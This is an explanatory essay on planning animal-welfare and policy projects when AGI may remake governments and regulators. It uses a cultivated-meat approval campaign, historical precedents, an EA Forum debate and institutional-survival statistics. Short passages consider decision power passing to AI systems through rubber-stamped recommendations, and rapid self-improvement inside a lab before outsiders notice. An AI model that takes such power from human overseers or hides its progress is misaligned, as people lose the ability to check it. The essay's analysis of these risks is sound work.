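# Planning for the long term when AI may change governments and institutions

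## What would it mean for a government or regulator to persist after AGI?

Long-term planning under advanced AI means choosing projects now whose results will arrive in a world that AI may have remade. Governments, regulators, laws and companies have always changed, so planning decades ahead has always carried some risk, but AI may change them faster than before. Some leaders of AI companies expect machines to match people at most intellectual work within a few years. If they are right, many projects that begin today will finish after that happens. The problem comes up in animal welfare strategy, AI policy and philanthropy.

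Suppose an animal charity wants a national food-safety agency to approve cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without slaughtering an animal. The charity's planner expects approval to take eight years of safety studies, paperwork and political argument, but thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive in three. If both guesses are right, the last five years of the campaign fall after AGI, and so does all of the benefit, since nobody can sell the product before it is approved. Whether to start the campaign therefore depends on the science, the budget, and whether an agency will still have the power to allow or block sales in year eight.

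### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a note for a grant-making foundation. The term describes AI's effect on the world without specifying what the AI can do. Karnofsky pointed out that a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences or making mass surveillance cheap.

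AGI, by contrast, is defined by its ability to do nearly all the intellectual work that skilled people do. Definitions differ on how capable it must be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) sets it at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

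These differences can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A planner who writes "AGI in three years" therefore has to specify which definition of AGI they mean.

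Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it similarly, comparing AI with the best humans. Genewein and colleagues' definition is much more demanding. It requires AI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

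An institution is a lasting set of rules and offices, such as a legislature, a regulator, a court system or property law. The food agency is an institution, and its current director is a person who holds one of its offices.

### Why the gap between AGI and superintelligence matters

Suppose AGI arrives in year three and the agency rules on cultivated meat in year eight. If superintelligence follows AGI by six months, then by the time of the ruling the agency will have spent four and a half years alongside machines far more capable than its scientists, its lawyers and the ministers above it. If the gap is five years, superintelligence arrives in the same year as the ruling. If the gap is fifteen years, the product is on the market for a decade before superintelligence arrives, in a society with a great deal of artificial labour but no machines far more capable than the people in charge. The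 campaign's prospects therefore depend on the gap between AGI and superintelligence, even when the date of AGI is fixed.

Forecasters disagree about how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence at least as much as they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues describe a gradual view, on which AI takes years to go from human-level to far superhuman and each improvement has visible effects before the next. On a rapid view, AI takes over AI research and makes years of progress in months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. This is called an intelligence explosion. Others expect persistent bottlenecks in hardware, data or theoretical insight, and think superintelligence might come a decade or more after AI that can fully automate research.

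New capabilities also take time to come into use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long, because software spreads faster and capable AI might help with its own rollout. Still, AGI could exist in year three while the food agency's reviewers work much as they did in year two.

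The gap also depends partly on policy. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) deliberately leaves out such a delay. Its dates are conditional forecasts, which hold only if AI moves as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A planner who uses one of these dates when asking whether governments will keep their power can easily overlook the assumption that governments won't use that power to slow AI.

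Genewein and colleagues think AI may bring a series of transformative changes rather than a single one when AGI arrives. An agency that copes well with AGI might then face something harder a few years later.

### Form, people, function and power

"Will the agency still exist?" sounds like one question. It bundles together at least four things that could survive or fail to.

A food safety agency's legal form is its name, founding statute, offices and procedures. The people in office are the director, review panels and staff. Its function is to find out whether a food will make anyone ill, and its power is the ability to determine whether that food is sold. Today all four belong to the same agency, so people don't need to distinguish them in ordinary speech.

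Bullock and colleagues start from an old distinction in the study of government between politics, which concerns who decides and who makes the rules, and administration, which concerns carrying them out. They imagine an AGI system doing a policy analyst's work. One sub-agent reviews licensing regulations, another checks case law, and a third contacts outside parties for data. A human administrator then approves or rejects the combined recommendation.

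If the food agency adopted that system, it would keep its form and its director, and software would perform its function. It would be harder to tell who held the power, because the organisation chart would look the same whether or not the official still made the decisions. The agency still decides if the official can understand the AI's recommendations, demand another feeding study and sometimes refuse. But if ten thousand recommendations arrive each week and the official signs every one, the decisions have moved to whoever trains or instructs the AI, or perhaps to the AI itself, even though each signature is genuine.

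A test of an institution's power needs to check both whether a different decision would have changed the result and whether the institution could have reached that decision on its own judgment. An agency that signs whatever a machine puts in front of it can pass the first part but fail the second. Even an agency that deliberates carefully fails the first part if shops ignore its decisions.

The most useful distinction for planning is between form and power. An institution persists in form if it keeps its name, offices and procedures, and in power if its decisions still determine what happens. Continuity of people matters less, since staff come and go even in normal times. The public mostly cares about continuity of function, because people want safe food and may not mind who checks it. But the function can move to another body, and that continuity doesn't help a campaign that has spent eight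 years persuading the old one.

### The Roman Senate and the British crown

The Roman Senate is the standard example of an institution that kept its form but lost its power. Augustus, who became sole ruler after Rome's civil wars, kept the Senate, and from 27 BC he presented his position as a set of powers that the Senate and people had granted him. Senators went on meeting, debating and voting for centuries. Some of the Senate's formal powers even grew. It took over the election of magistrates from the popular assemblies after Augustus died in AD 14, it sat as a high court, and its decrees came to have the force of law. Someone who tracked only its legal powers might have concluded that the Senate was getting stronger.

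Meanwhile the emperors held nearly all the legions and the richest commands, and decided whose careers advanced. In AD 41, after conspirators murdered the emperor Caligula, senators met and debated a return to the republic. The Praetorian Guard, the emperor's household troops, had already picked his uncle Claudius to succeed him. The Senate soon voted Claudius his powers by the proper procedure. The vote had legal effect, but the senators had no real freedom to vote otherwise.

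The Roman Senate's functions passed to others, while many of its people stayed. Augustus removed hundreds of senators, but many of the old families remained and kept their rank. The emperor and his household took over war, finance and diplomacy, which the Senate had once directed.

Britain's monarchy lost its powers more slowly, and mostly after the king himself had been replaced. In 1688 James II fled, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary. Bullock and colleagues briefly describe the revolution as establishing parliamentary sovereignty and limiting the monarch's authority. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the crown from suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent, but William III still chose his own ministers, ran foreign policy and vetoed bills. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse assent to a bill, in 1708. In 1834 William IV dismissed a government that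 had a majority in the House of Commons, but the government he appointed instead lasted only a few months before the Commons forced him to take back the old prime minister.

The British royal veto fell out of use without being abolished, and its legal form is much the same as it was under Queen Anne. In 1690, a subject with a petition had good reason to take it to the king. By 1850, it made more sense to take it to ministers and the Commons, though nobody could name the year in which that changed. The same process strengthened Parliament, an equally old institution, which gained most of the power the crown lost. Whether the British government persisted therefore depends on which part of it we mean.

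In both stories, power passed from some people to others, so neither is a close precedent for a transfer of power to machines.

### Four outcomes

Separating an institution's form from its power gives four broad groups of possible futures, shown here for the food agency in year eight.

| Outcome | The agency's form | The power to decide | The approval campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions continue much as now | Same offices and procedures | With the agency | Works as planned |
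| They adapt and stay in charge | Altered, perhaps heavily: AI reviewers, new rules of evidence | With the agency or its lawful successor | A ruling still counts, though the old paperwork and timetable may not |
| They keep their form but lose power | Same on paper | With somebody or something else | The charity can win the approval and change nothing |
| They are replaced | Gone | With new bodies, or with nobody | No one is left to grant the approval, and an earlier one may be void |

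Institutional stasis, the table's top row, is the assumption that existing institutions will go on working after AGI much as they do now. Planners easily confuse it with adaptation, because the agency survives in both cases. But an agency that adapts might rule in six months on evidence from simulations, and six years of traditional dossier-building would then be a waste even though the regulator was still working well.

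The line between adaptation and replacement is blurry too, but lawful succession is a reasonable place to draw it. If the legislature merges the food agency into a new one that honours its past rulings, the agency has adapted, whereas a new authority that starts afresh replaces it.

A regulator can lose power because the state becomes too strong or because it becomes too weak. Bullock and colleagues borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which free societies occupy a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its citizens to check, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. AGI could push a country toward either one. In a despotic state, the government as a whole is more powerful than ever, but the food agency approves whatever the ruler wants approved. In an absent one, the agency makes its rulings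 independently, but sellers ignore them. Both cases belong in the third row of the table, but the charity would need quite different plans for each.

Any claim about which outcome will occur needs to specify an institution and a date, because institutions in the same country can have different outcomes and a single institution can pass through several. Courts might adapt while a regulator becomes a rubber stamp. An agency might adapt well to AGI, hold real power during the gap between AGI and superintelligence, and then lose it.

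### Levers and the institutions behind them

A lever is the mechanism through which a project is meant to have its effect, such as a statute, a corporate pledge or an AI developer's specification (the document that sets out how the developer's models should behave). For the charity, the lever is the agency's approval, which probably takes up one line of the plan.

That line depends on many laws and institutions. A statute has to give the agency authority over new foods. Inspectors and courts have to punish people who sell unapproved food, or approval is worth nothing. Contract and property law have to be reliable enough for a company to borrow against future sales and build a factory. All of this has to keep working long after year eight, because an approval that lapses in year nine would save very few animals.

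Other levers depend on different conditions. A supermarket chain's pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens works only while the chain exists, people there still choose what it buys, and those people fear bad publicity. An endowment meant to pay out in forty years needs property law, courts that will enforce a trust, and money that still has value. A clause on animals in an AI developer's specification depends on the company keeping control of its models and being willing to follow its own document, and does not depend on the food agency.

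Planners seldom write down the assumption that institutions will keep working, and they are usually right not to. In quiet times, the chance that courts will stop enforcing contracts within five or ten years is tiny. It is also about the same for every project, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. Rethink Priorities' *Report AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) is unusual in stating its assumption. It counts regulatory capacity and political bans among the obstacles to cultivated meat, and notes that this assumes no AGI or transformative AI in the next five years. Advocates dispute how far such an assumption should guide strategy.

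Leaving institutions out of a plan is a mistake when the levers being compared depend on different institutions that face different risks. The omission then affects the levers unequally and can change which project ranks first. The charity's planner can fix this by adding a column to the plan that lists, for each lever, the institutions it depends on, how long each must last, and whether the project needs the institution's form or its power. For the approval campaign, the column would list the agency's power in year eight and the power of courts and inspectors for decades afterwards.

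## Is assuming unchanged institutions a forecast or a simplification?

After listing the institutions behind each lever, a planner has to make an assumption about how long they will last. In March 2026, two people argued about whether assuming no change is a prediction or just a way to keep the analysis manageable, and one of them rewrote part of her work over the next week.

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The forum held a week of debate on whether AGI that goes well for humans would also go well for animals. *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), an index of that week's contributions, lists a 25 March post by Hannah McKay, an animal welfare researcher at Rethink Priorities, titled "Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI".

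### The argument under the cultivated meat post

McKay listed seven things that would all have to be true for AGI to solve cultivated meat. Someone, or the AGI itself, would have to make it a priority. AGI would have to finish the science, including how to grow whole cuts such as steaks, and then make production affordable on a large scale. Regulators would have to speed up or disappear, governments would have to reverse their bans, and consumers would have to choose the product. All of this would have to happen together, and soon enough to help animals.

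McKay thought AGI could probably solve the scientific problems, but factories would take longer. By one estimate she cited, producing about 0.3% of the world's meat from cultivated cells in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's current capacity in bioreactors, the steel vessels in which cells grow. The political obstacles looked harder still. Food agencies might use AI to read applications, but the law and fear of blame could leave final decisions to humans, who might not keep up with the number of AI-designed products even if each review became quicker. Several US states, Italy and Hungary had already banned or restricted cultivated meat, and she saw no obvious way for AGI to reverse the farm lobby's influence.

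The political half of this analysis makes sense only if agencies, legislatures and lobbies still matter. A commenter objected to this assumption. The commenter was almost certainly Michael Dickens, who repeated the argument nearly word for word four days later in his own post, *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (Dickens, 2026).

McKay had defined AGI as AI that does competent to expert work across many fields, and had set superintelligence aside. The commenter first objected that superintelligence would follow quickly unless society deliberately stopped AI development, and would make regulators and political opposition meaningless. Even if AI stopped at the level of a 99th-percentile human, the commenter argued, cheap copies working in parallel would push unemployment close to 100%, and government as we know it would probably not survive.

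McKay replied that her caveats already covered a quick jump to superintelligence. She wanted to describe the real obstacles so that readers could adjust their own views. She chose a narrow definition of AGI because she thought it made "actionable analysis" possible, and she asked how else anyone should reason about worlds where today's trends are no guide.

Dickens quotes the original caveats, which gave the same reason for keeping today's institutions: "we focus on existing institutional structures because they allow actionable analysis". The commenter answered that predicting no change "is still a prediction", and that someone who finds politics after AGI unpredictable should write "too difficult to predict" next to regulators, bans and consumers. If the aim is to make analysis easy, the commenter argued, it would be better to assume that the first AGI becomes a world government whose values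 come from its developer's specification, or constitution, because the analyst could then ignore politics and read the document. The commenter also thought this future was more likely than one with unchanged institutions, though still pretty unlikely.

The world government example is a good objection to McKay's reasoning. If ease of analysis were a good reason to assume something, we should all be planning for a world government. Some assumptions make it easier to get answers, but that gives us no reason to think the answers apply to the world we'll live in.

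The example is much weaker as a forecast. The commenter gave no probability for either future and compared a very specific outcome with a broad one, since institutions could persist for two years or forty, in one country or in most. The comparison also needs a date, because a world government may well be less likely than working food agencies in the first year after AGI and more likely thirty years later. A world government also might not be easy to analyse, since reading the constitution only helps if the AI follows it.

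In her last reply, McKay conceded that she could have worded the point about actionable analysis better, and she added a different kind of reason: institutions and consumer tastes might be slow to change, at least for a while. Society might insist on human decision-makers for longer than the commenter expected, because old rules linger or because people prefer a slower process with a person in it. Shoppers might still want food they know and trust, however rich they become. McKay wrote that anyone who put the chance of all this at zero would be right to disagree with her analysis.

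On 28 March she revised the post's caveats and removed an opening table of obstacles that might remain after AGI, because the table made the post read like her own predictions. On 31 March she replaced the introduction with a new summary. In the revised caveats, she no longer appeals to actionable analysis. She presents persisting institutions as one plausible scenario among many, and argues that studying it could help identify actions that work across a range of futures.

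### Forecast, stated condition and unstated default

In the reply about stickiness, McKay treated persistence as a forecast, a claim that something will probably happen, which can turn out to be wrong. A useful forecast needs an institution, a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that the food agency's rulings will still decide what shops sell in 2034. It also needs evidence. McKay offered a mechanism (people wanting humans in charge) but no probability, and "possible" could mean anything from 2% to 90%.

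People who forecast upheaval bear the same burden of proof. Dickens writes that there is no plausible middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. He also reverses McKay's sentence about the farm lobby, writing that there is no obvious mechanism by which the politics of 2026 would still have any force after AGI. This is a fair challenge to anyone who has assumed persistence without argument, but being unable to think of a mechanism is weak evidence on either side. A commenter called titotal replied that someone in 1965 would have been baffled by a future in which immensely powerful computers fit in a pocket and yet no human has travelled beyond the Moon. Technology can change enormously in one direction and stall in another, and it's hard to tell in advance which will happen.

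Stating unchanged institutions as a condition is a more modest claim than forecasting them. The analyst says "if institutions persist, then these obstacles will matter" without claiming that institutions will persist. If they collapse, the analysis becomes irrelevant rather than false. McKay's edited post uses the assumption this way. But the analyst has to keep the condition explicit throughout, including in the recommendation, and anyone who acts on the recommendation has to estimate the condition's probability, because a funder can't decide how much to spend from the condition alone.

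A summary can easily drop the assumption that institutions stay unchanged. The day after McKay's post appeared, Toby Tremlett (2026) hosted a live discussion on the forum, *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, and shared an AI-written summary of the week so far. According to the summary, McKay argued that regulatory, political and consumer barriers form a chain with a low combined probability of resolution. It left out that her argument depends on today's institutions and that her probabilities were only examples. In the same discussion, McKay listed how hard today's laws will be to change as an open question.

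Most plans, though, assume without saying so that institutions will stay the same. Dickens quotes an advocate who wrote that once cultivated meat arrives, the movement will need skilled campaigners, policy expertise and relationships with policymakers. That may be true, but only if policymakers still make policy and human campaigners still have some use. Planners who leave this assumption unstated are in effect forecasting a 100% chance that it holds, without the evidence such a forecast would need.

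The assumption of unchanged institutions probably persists because people who share it rarely have to defend it to each other. A commenter under *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, another post on the forum, noticed that animal advocates, the commenter included, seem to picture AGI quite differently from people who work on AI safety. Readers who imagine AGI as millions of tireless experts will notice at once that a plan takes parliaments for granted, but those who imagine a very good research tool won't.

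### Nearcasting and where it stops

In *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022), Holden Karnofsky calls it "nearcasting" to answer strategic questions about transformative AI on the stated assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, for example because developers build it soon with roughly the methods they already use. He made this assumption to get concrete answers, without claiming it as a forecast, so that he could then ask which differences between the imagined world and the real one would change those answers.

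In companion essays, he worked through what an imaginary AI company called Magma should do when it is close to building transformative AI. He also imagined a monitoring body that tracks dangerous projects and tries to stop them, which could be either a private nonprofit or an agency backed by a treaty. No existing body had those powers. So even a nearcast can include institutional change, as long as the analyst starts from a familiar world and says what they have added.

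A nearcast assumes that the world stays roughly the same until transformative AI arrives. The assumption is defensible up to that point because transformative AI can't remake courts and regulators before it exists. Weaker AI could still change them, which is one reason nearcasts suit short timelines. McKay's post is about what happens after transformative AI arrives, when this defence no longer applies, so it needs a different argument that institutions will persist. The same is true of the charity that expects AGI in year three and an approval in year eight. Nearcasting might justify treating the agency as unchanged for the first three years, but the charity needs a separate forecast for the other five.

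Rethink Priorities' follow-up report, *AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026), avoids this difficulty by looking only about five years ahead. (Hannah Moulange appears to be McKay under another surname, since Rethink Priorities has published the same staff biography under both.) Moulange and McAuliffe reviewed the AI tools available in April 2026 and considered which obstacles those tools could reduce in that time. They thought AI could help with cell biology and taste, could partly help with slow regulators, and probably couldn't help with political bans. They assumed there would be no AGI during the five years and went no further because longer forecasts bring in a non-trivial chance of transformative AI. They list short AI timelines among the ways their analysis could be wrong.

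Moulange and McAuliffe assume that AGI doesn't arrive, whereas McKay's March post assumed that it does and that institutions persist anyway. Assuming that institutions stay the same is much safer in the case without AGI, because food agencies usually keep operating through five-year periods of that kind.

However, Moulange and McAuliffe recommend that funders who consider cultivated meat promising work to prevent further bans, whether or not they think AI changes the strategy. The work would happen within the five-year window, but much of the benefit would come later, when companies can make enough cultivated meat to replace a noticeable share of farming. A funder who counts those later benefits in full is assuming unchanged institutions beyond the period for which that assumption was reasonable.

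### Working through the 11%

McKay put numbers on five of her seven requirements to show how a chain of likely steps can have an unlikely result. She labelled them as examples and not predictions. They were 95% for the science, 85% for manufacturing, 50% for regulators speeding up, 40% for political opposition easing and 70% for consumers accepting the product. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is their product:

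0.95 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.113, or about 11%.

Now take out the regulatory and political steps, as if nobody could block the product any more:

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.7 ≈ 0.565, or about 57%.

Without the two steps that depend most directly on government, the estimate would be five times as high. The 11% is a forecast conditional on governments and regulators still having the power to stop people selling food.

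To get an overall probability of success, a planner has to average over whether institutions persist. If p is the chance that they do, the overall chance of success is p times the chance if they persist, plus (1 − p) times the chance if they don't. McKay's example gives 11% if they persist. Suppose we know nothing about what would block cultivated meat if they don't. The chance of success in that case could be anywhere from zero, if whatever replaces today's governments forbids it, to 57%, if nothing stands in the way. With p at 0.5, the overall chance is between 0.5 × 0.113, about 6%, and 0.5 × 0.113 + 0.5 × 0.565, about 34%.

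| Chance that institutions persist | Lowest overall chance of success | Highest overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 6% | 34% |
| 10% | 1% | 52% |

The single figure of 11% comes from the top row, where the planner is certain that institutions will persist. At 90% certainty, the range is narrow enough that leaving out the possibility that they change does little harm. At 50%, the range is wide, mostly because the planner knows little about what would happen if institutions changed, a case the original calculation didn't include.

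Even these ranges understate the planner's uncertainty, because they assume that the odds for science, manufacturing and consumers stay the same if institutions fall. A society that has lost its governments might also have lost its supermarkets, for example. Someone who knew nothing about that world would have to put the chance of success there anywhere from 0 to 100%. With p at 0.5, the overall range would then be 6% to 56%.

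Assuming that institutions will persist also biases the advice toward spending on political campaigns. In McKay's chain, regulators and bans are obstacles, so the assumption makes cultivated meat look less likely to succeed. It also makes campaigning for approval look more useful. If the agency loses its power, it no longer blocks cultivated meat, and a charity gains nothing by winning its approval. McKay suggested that regulation, politics and consumer trust could warrant attention now because AGI seems least likely to help with them. For regulation and politics, that advice assumes both that the current obstacles will remain and that campaigning to remove them will still be useful.

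Multiplying the five numbers also assumes that success at one step doesn't change the odds at another. McKay pointed out that this is imperfect. Good science makes manufacturing easier, while successful manufacturing might frighten the farm lobby into fighting harder. Even if all five percentages stay the same, the combined chance can be anything from zero to 40%, depending on how the steps are related. It can't exceed 40% because the least likely step has to succeed too. In a milder case, if political opposition eases 70% of the time when regulators have sped up and 10% of the time when they haven't, the overall chance that it eases is still 40%, but the combined chance of all five steps rises from 11% to about 20%.

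The regulatory and political steps are correlated because both depend on whether institutions survive. Suppose again that p is 0.5, and that both obstacles vanish if institutions fall. Averaged over the two worlds, the regulatory step has a 75% chance of success and the political step a 70% chance. Multiplying those averages by the other three numbers gives 30%, but the correct answer is 34%, because both obstacles vanish together in half of the cases. The gap is small here, but a planner who allows for upheaval by raising each percentage separately will still get the wrong answer, since upheaval would affect several steps at once.

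Another commenter objected that none of these steps happens just once. Governments may ban cultivated meat, lift the ban and then reinstate it before policy settles. A 40% chance that opposition eases means little without a date, since it could be far too high for 2030 and far too low for 2060. Adding dates would improve the estimate, but it would also make it harder to assume that institutions stay the same, because they have more time to change by the later dates.

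### When "too hard to predict" is an honest answer

One response is that nobody can predict governments after AGI, so planners should leave the matter out. Replying to comments on *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens calls it pretty reasonable to leave AI out of one's priorities because it is too unpredictable, and sees some merit in favouring traditional advocacy that looks good in the near term. But he objects to predicting that AGI will solve the technical problems of cultivated meat and leave the regulatory hurdles in place. He argues that if AGI is too unpredictable to forecast, nobody should forecast which technical problems it will solve.

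An analyst can't claim ignorance only where it's convenient, but can reasonably know more about one thing than another. We might have good evidence that AI speeds up biology and very little about what it does to parliaments. An analyst could then honestly give the scientific claim a probability of 95% and leave the probability of the political one unknown. The result would have to be a range, something like 6% to 34%, to reflect that unknown. A single figure such as 11% would mean that someone had assumed a probability for the political claim without saying so.

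A planner who has no idea what will happen to regulators may also still have a view about religious institutions. Bella (2026), in *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway*, suggested working on religious certification, since clean meat that isn't halal would be no use to perhaps two billion people. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, approved eating cultivated meat, subject to conditions. That ruling matters as long as believers trust religious scholars, and they might continue to do so even after food agencies had lost their power.

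Planners find it harder to stay neutral about whether institutions will change when they have to choose what to fund. Suppose the charity can fund the approval campaign, which would do 100 units of good if the agency still has power in year eight and none otherwise. For the same cost, it could fund a welfare campaign that finishes before AGI and does 30 units of good for certain. A planner who wants to do the most good on average and picks the approval campaign is assuming that the agency has more than a 30% chance of keeping its power, even if they never state a probability.

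Declining to forecast is easiest to justify for the welfare campaign, because its benefits arrive before AGI and the agency's later fate doesn't change the decision. A forecast is also unnecessary when comparing options that all depend on the same institution for the same length of time. Neither condition applies to the approval campaign. If the planner calls the agency's future too hard to predict but still counts the campaign's benefits in full from year eight onwards, the planner has returned to the default assumption that the agency has a 100% chance of surviving.

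A better argument for concentrating on worlds where institutions persist comes from the forum user JamesÖz, in a comment under Dickens's post. He suggested that if the future is very strange, today's advocates probably can't do much to shape it, so most of the difference they can make lies in worlds that stay fairly normal. This can be true even if normal worlds are unlikely, because a planner should care about the probability of a world multiplied by how much they can change in it. The planner still needs a rough estimate of that probability, since a tenfold advantage in influence makes up for a one in ten chance but not for a one in a thousand chance.

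## How well have governments and regulators survived past upheavals?

To estimate roughly how likely an institution is to last, a planner can start with how often similar ones have lasted. Political scientists have counted how often constitutions, government agencies and countries have ended. Their results differ by a factor of ten, and much of the gap comes from what each researcher chose to count.

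### Counting dead constitutions, agencies and countries

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tried to list every constitution in force in an independent country between 1789 and 2006, and found 792 (*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, 2007). Countries had replaced 518 of these and suspended another 82, which left 192 still in force. Because nobody knows how long those 192 will last, they used the methods medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They estimated that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median at 19 years.

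Constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. Wars, coups and other crises raised the risk of a constitution ending, but over half survived even major shocks. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution has a 70% chance of reaching age 50 if it is fairly easy to amend, and a 13% chance if it is fairly hard to amend.

The classic study of how long government agencies survive is Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman checked which of 175 agencies in US executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. Only 27, about 15%, had disappeared, which fitted the common belief that agencies live forever.

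*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) got a very different answer by following 426 US agencies from their creation, starting in 1946. By the end of 1997, the government had terminated 251 of them, or 59%, although the paper prints 62%.

Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they are. Every agency on the 1923 list had already survived its early years, and an agency that Congress created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 would not appear in the study. Lewis's sample has the opposite bias because it contains only agencies founded after the war, none with a long record. Lewis also found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. The risk is probably closer to Kaufman's figure for a food regulator with a founding statute and eighty years of history, and closer to Lewis's for an AI safety office that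 a president set up last year.

Countries last longer than most constitutions. Half of those on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's *State Death* (2007), which counted polities that the standard dataset had left out, but very few have disappeared since 1945. Fazal argued in *State Death in the International System* (2004) that countries caught between two rivals were especially vulnerable. Some countries later returned, including Korea and Cambodia, which had vanished under colonial rule (Asian Review of Books, review of *Before Colonization*).

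Conquest has been rare since 1945, and one possible explanation is that governments came to regard it as illegitimate. Lemke (2025) tests this explanation in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*. If it is right, the low rate depends on a norm that could fail. In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) thinks the norm is already crumbling, and points to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

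Spreading each result evenly over its period gives a rough hazard rate, the chance that something still working will stop working in a given year. For Lewis's agencies, the rate below is the number of terminations divided by the 6,550 agency-years in the data.

| What the researcher counted | Period | Result | Rough hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | 1789–2006 | Half gone by age 18 | 3.8% a year |
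| US agencies that existed in 1923 (Kaufman) | 1923–1973 | 15% gone | 0.3% a year |
| US agencies created after 1945 (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | 59% gone | 3.8% a year |
| Countries on the map in 1816 (Fazal) | 1816 to the 2000s | Half gone | 0.4% a year |

All of these measure persistence in form much better than persistence in power. The Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, but its government stayed authoritarian through nearly all of them. Each new constitution counts as the death of the last one, even when little changed in who ruled. The reverse happened in Chile, where the constitution that General Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980 outlived the dictatorship. Elkins and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and chose to study written documents because documents have clear dates.

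Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government closed it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In the second case, much of the work usually continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. A charity that had won a ruling from such an agency might have lost nothing, because a lawful successor can honour old rulings. But an agency that approves whatever the president wants counts as alive as long as it keeps its name. The first problem makes Lewis's rate of agency deaths too high for the charity's purposes, the second makes it too low, and the data don't show which effect is larger.

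The count of countries comes closest to measuring power. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, describe state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy, so a state that dies loses at least some power to decide. But a state can lose control in practice without losing it formally. Poland in 1950 had a foreign ministry, embassies and a seat at the United Nations, so it was alive by this definition, even though Moscow set the limits of its foreign policy.

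### Four governments and the Industrial Revolution

Annual averages mix quiet decades with violent ones. For someone worried about transformative AI, a more useful guide is how institutions fared during the Industrial Revolution, the usual comparison.

Britain kept its Parliament throughout industrialisation. In 1830 Manchester, by then a major industrial city, had no member of Parliament of its own, while Old Sarum, a hill with no residents, had two. After riots and a long fight with the House of Lords, the Reform Act of 1832 abolished seats like Old Sarum's and gave the vote to more of the middle class. Acts in 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to most working men. In 1911 the Lords lost their absolute veto over most laws. By 1918 nearly all men could vote, along with women over 30 who met a property test.

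Parliament kept its form and its power as an institution, but power within it moved from landowners to a mass electorate. This matters to anyone who relies on a particular policy, because an institution that survives can still reverse it. In 1815 Parliament passed the Corn Laws, which benefited landowners by keeping out cheap foreign grain, and in 1846 it repealed them by its usual procedure.

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who had governed Japan since 1603, fell before the country began to industrialise. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports. Samurai from two powerful domains used the humiliation against the shogun, and in 1868 they overthrew his government in the name of the emperor, whose court had kept its rank for centuries without governing. The new rulers built factories after abolishing the domains and the samurai's privileges.

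China's Qing dynasty survived for about seventy years after its first defeat by an industrial power, Britain, in 1842. It bought modern weapons and built arsenals, but began serious political reforms only after 1901. The court abolished the old civil service examinations in 1905 and allowed elected provincial assemblies in 1909. In 1911, units of the dynasty's new army mutinied, and many of those assemblies sided with the rebels. The last emperor abdicated in 1912.

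Tsarist Russia industrialised very fast from the 1890s. After losing a war to Japan and facing a revolution in 1905, the tsar conceded an elected parliament, the Duma. In 1907 his government, unhappy with the election results, rewrote the electoral law to favour landowners. The monarchy collapsed in 1917, during the First World War.

Several differences could explain why Britain's government survived. Britain industrialised first and slowly, so it never had to face an enemy with machines it lacked. It didn't lose a major war on its own soil. Its legislature could also admit new groups by passing an ordinary law. The Qing and the tsars offered a share of power late, and the tsars later took some of it back. The last explanation fits Elkins and colleagues' finding that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, although their data leave out Britain because it has no single written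 constitution.

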